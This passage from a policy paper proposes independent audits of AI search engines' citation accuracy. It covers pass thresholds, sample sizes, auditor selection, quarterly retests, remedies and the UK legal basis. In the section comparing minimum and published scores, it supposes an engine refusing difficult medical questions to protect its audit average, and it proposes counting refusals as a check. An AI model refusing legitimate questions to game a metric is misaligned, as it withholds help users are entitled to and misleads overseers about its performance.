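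The auditor keeps all the questions private and replaces a third of them each time. From each of the first 600 answers, the auditor samples three citations and five statements that need support. An engine passes only if the lower end of its 95% interval is at or above the minimum, so it has to score somewhat higher than the minimum.

| Property | Minimum | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Links open the cited page | 95% | 96.5% |
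| Citations support their statement | 80% | 82.1% |
| Everyday statements have full support | 80% | 82.3% |
| High-stakes statements have full support | 90% | 92.3% |
| Sources are visible on a phone without a tap | 90% | 92.2% |
| Answers cover what the user asked | 90% | 92.2% |
| The original gets the credit | None yet | Published |
| Users follow the links | None | Published |

The required scores assume one link per answer in the first row and a correlation of 0.2 between statements or citations from the same answer. They don't account for the judge's errors, which would widen the margins. People could do all the grading instead. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed four minutes per answer, so one person could grade 600 answers in about 40 hours, which is affordable for a product with millions of users. Today's answers are longer, but the auditor grades only a sample of each.

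The minimums are judgment calls, informed by how engines have scored in recent tests. The ten models Seo and colleagues tested passed on 69.4% of citations overall, so an average engine would miss the minimum in the second row, while the best ones would meet it. The completeness row is meant to stop an engine from passing by deleting every statement it can't support.

Credit to the original has no minimum score because engines are so far from any standard worth setting. In Bridgman and Owen's audit, the rate of naming the right outlet reached at most 16%. That isn't a direct measure of credit to originals, but it suggests that every engine would fail a minimum of 80% and that a minimum of 10% would be pointless. Publishing the score first would show what is achievable. Clicks have no minimum because an engine can get more of them by giving worse answers.

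Some results will be too close to the minimum to judge from one round of questions. If an engine scores 82.0% on citations, its interval runs from 79.9% to 84.1%, so the auditor can't be confident that it meets the 80% minimum. The auditor should then ask another 600 questions. If the score stays the same, the interval narrows to between 80.5% and 83.5%, and the engine passes. An engine whose true rate is 82.1% will pass the first round only about half the time, so developers should aim for 84% or more.

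An independent auditor should run the test, and the regulator should choose the auditor. If the company chose, auditors would have a reason to be lenient to get hired again. The company would pay for the audit and supply its logs for the test questions so the auditor could investigate failures. In the UK, the CMA's power to commission a report from a skilled person could provide much of this for Google without a new law. But the CMA couldn't make Google wait for the results before releasing a product, because the conduct requirement contains no approval step.

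The auditor would repeat the full test every three months, since the pages that engines cite can change substantially within ten weeks. Between these tests, the company would run 100 fixed questions after every change to the model, the search system or the display. If it checks five statements from each answer, a support rate of about 85% has a margin of error of 4.2 points. The difference between two such runs has a margin of about 6 points, though using the same questions both times should reduce that somewhat. This quick test would catch a serious fault but miss a gradual decline, so the full test has to continue.

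The response to a failure should depend on which row the engine failed. If links don't work or sources are hidden on phones, the company can usually fix the software within days and rerun that part of the test. If support for health answers is too low, the company should show ordinary search results for those questions until the engine passes on a new set of questions. This is practical because Google already turns off AI Overviews for some breaking news. For everyday answers, the company could have a month to improve the engine or return to the previous version. Fines make most sense for a company that hides results or keeps failing.

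### Minimum scores or published ones

A minimum score has a clear consequence, and it protects people who would never read an audit. But it gives a company no reason to improve once it has passed. A company might also make its engine refuse difficult medical questions to protect its average score, although those are the questions on which a careful answer with a good source would help most. The auditor would therefore need to count refusals and publish the number.

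Publishing scores rewards improvement at every level without requiring anyone to set a minimum score, but it works only if someone acts on the scores. Few users will choose an engine for its citation precision, because people seldom open the citations they already get. Publishers could use the scores when deciding whether to opt out, and journalists would report a bad one. Companies that buy AI services for legal or medical work might care most.

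The two approaches suit different properties. Minimums are reasonable for working links and for support behind medical claims, because a broken link is a fault and nobody benefits from an unsupported medical claim. Crediting the original source is harder to define and measure, and publishing scores would let researchers improve the test before anyone's product depended on it. A regulator could also publish every score for a year before enforcing any minimum, to learn whether the minimums it had chosen were too easy or too strict.

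### One company or all of them

The UK rule applies only to Google because the law ties conduct requirements to strategic market status. That limit makes sense for the opt-out, because publishers can block a small engine and lose almost nothing, but until 2026 they couldn't keep their pages out of AI Overviews without damaging their place in Google's ordinary results. They also can't expect a new competitor to reduce their dependence on Google soon. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) expected the CMA's proposed package of search requirements to change market shares only marginally.

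The argument is much weaker for the accuracy of citations. A patient who gets a badly sourced answer about warfarin is in the same danger whether it came from Google, ChatGPT or Perplexity. A rule for Google alone would also produce figures that mean little without other companies' figures to compare them with, which is the problem that led the CMA to drop factuality metrics. If every large engine had to take the same test, Google couldn't complain of being singled out, and publishers and users could compare the results.

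A start-up with a few thousand users can't pay for an audit every three months, so requiring one of every company would protect rich companies like Google from competition. The regulator could exempt engines below a certain number of users from the audits, but still require their links to work and their citations to name the page correctly. It could also publish an older set of test questions so that small companies could check their own engines for free.

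The UK would probably need two laws to do this. Competition law can keep handling Google's power over publishers, including the opt-out and the click data. Consumer protection law, which covers misleading claims by any business, is a more natural basis for requiring citations to support the statements they are attached to. Readers take a marker beside a claim to mean that the evidence is on the cited page, and if it isn't there, they have been misled no matter how large the company is.
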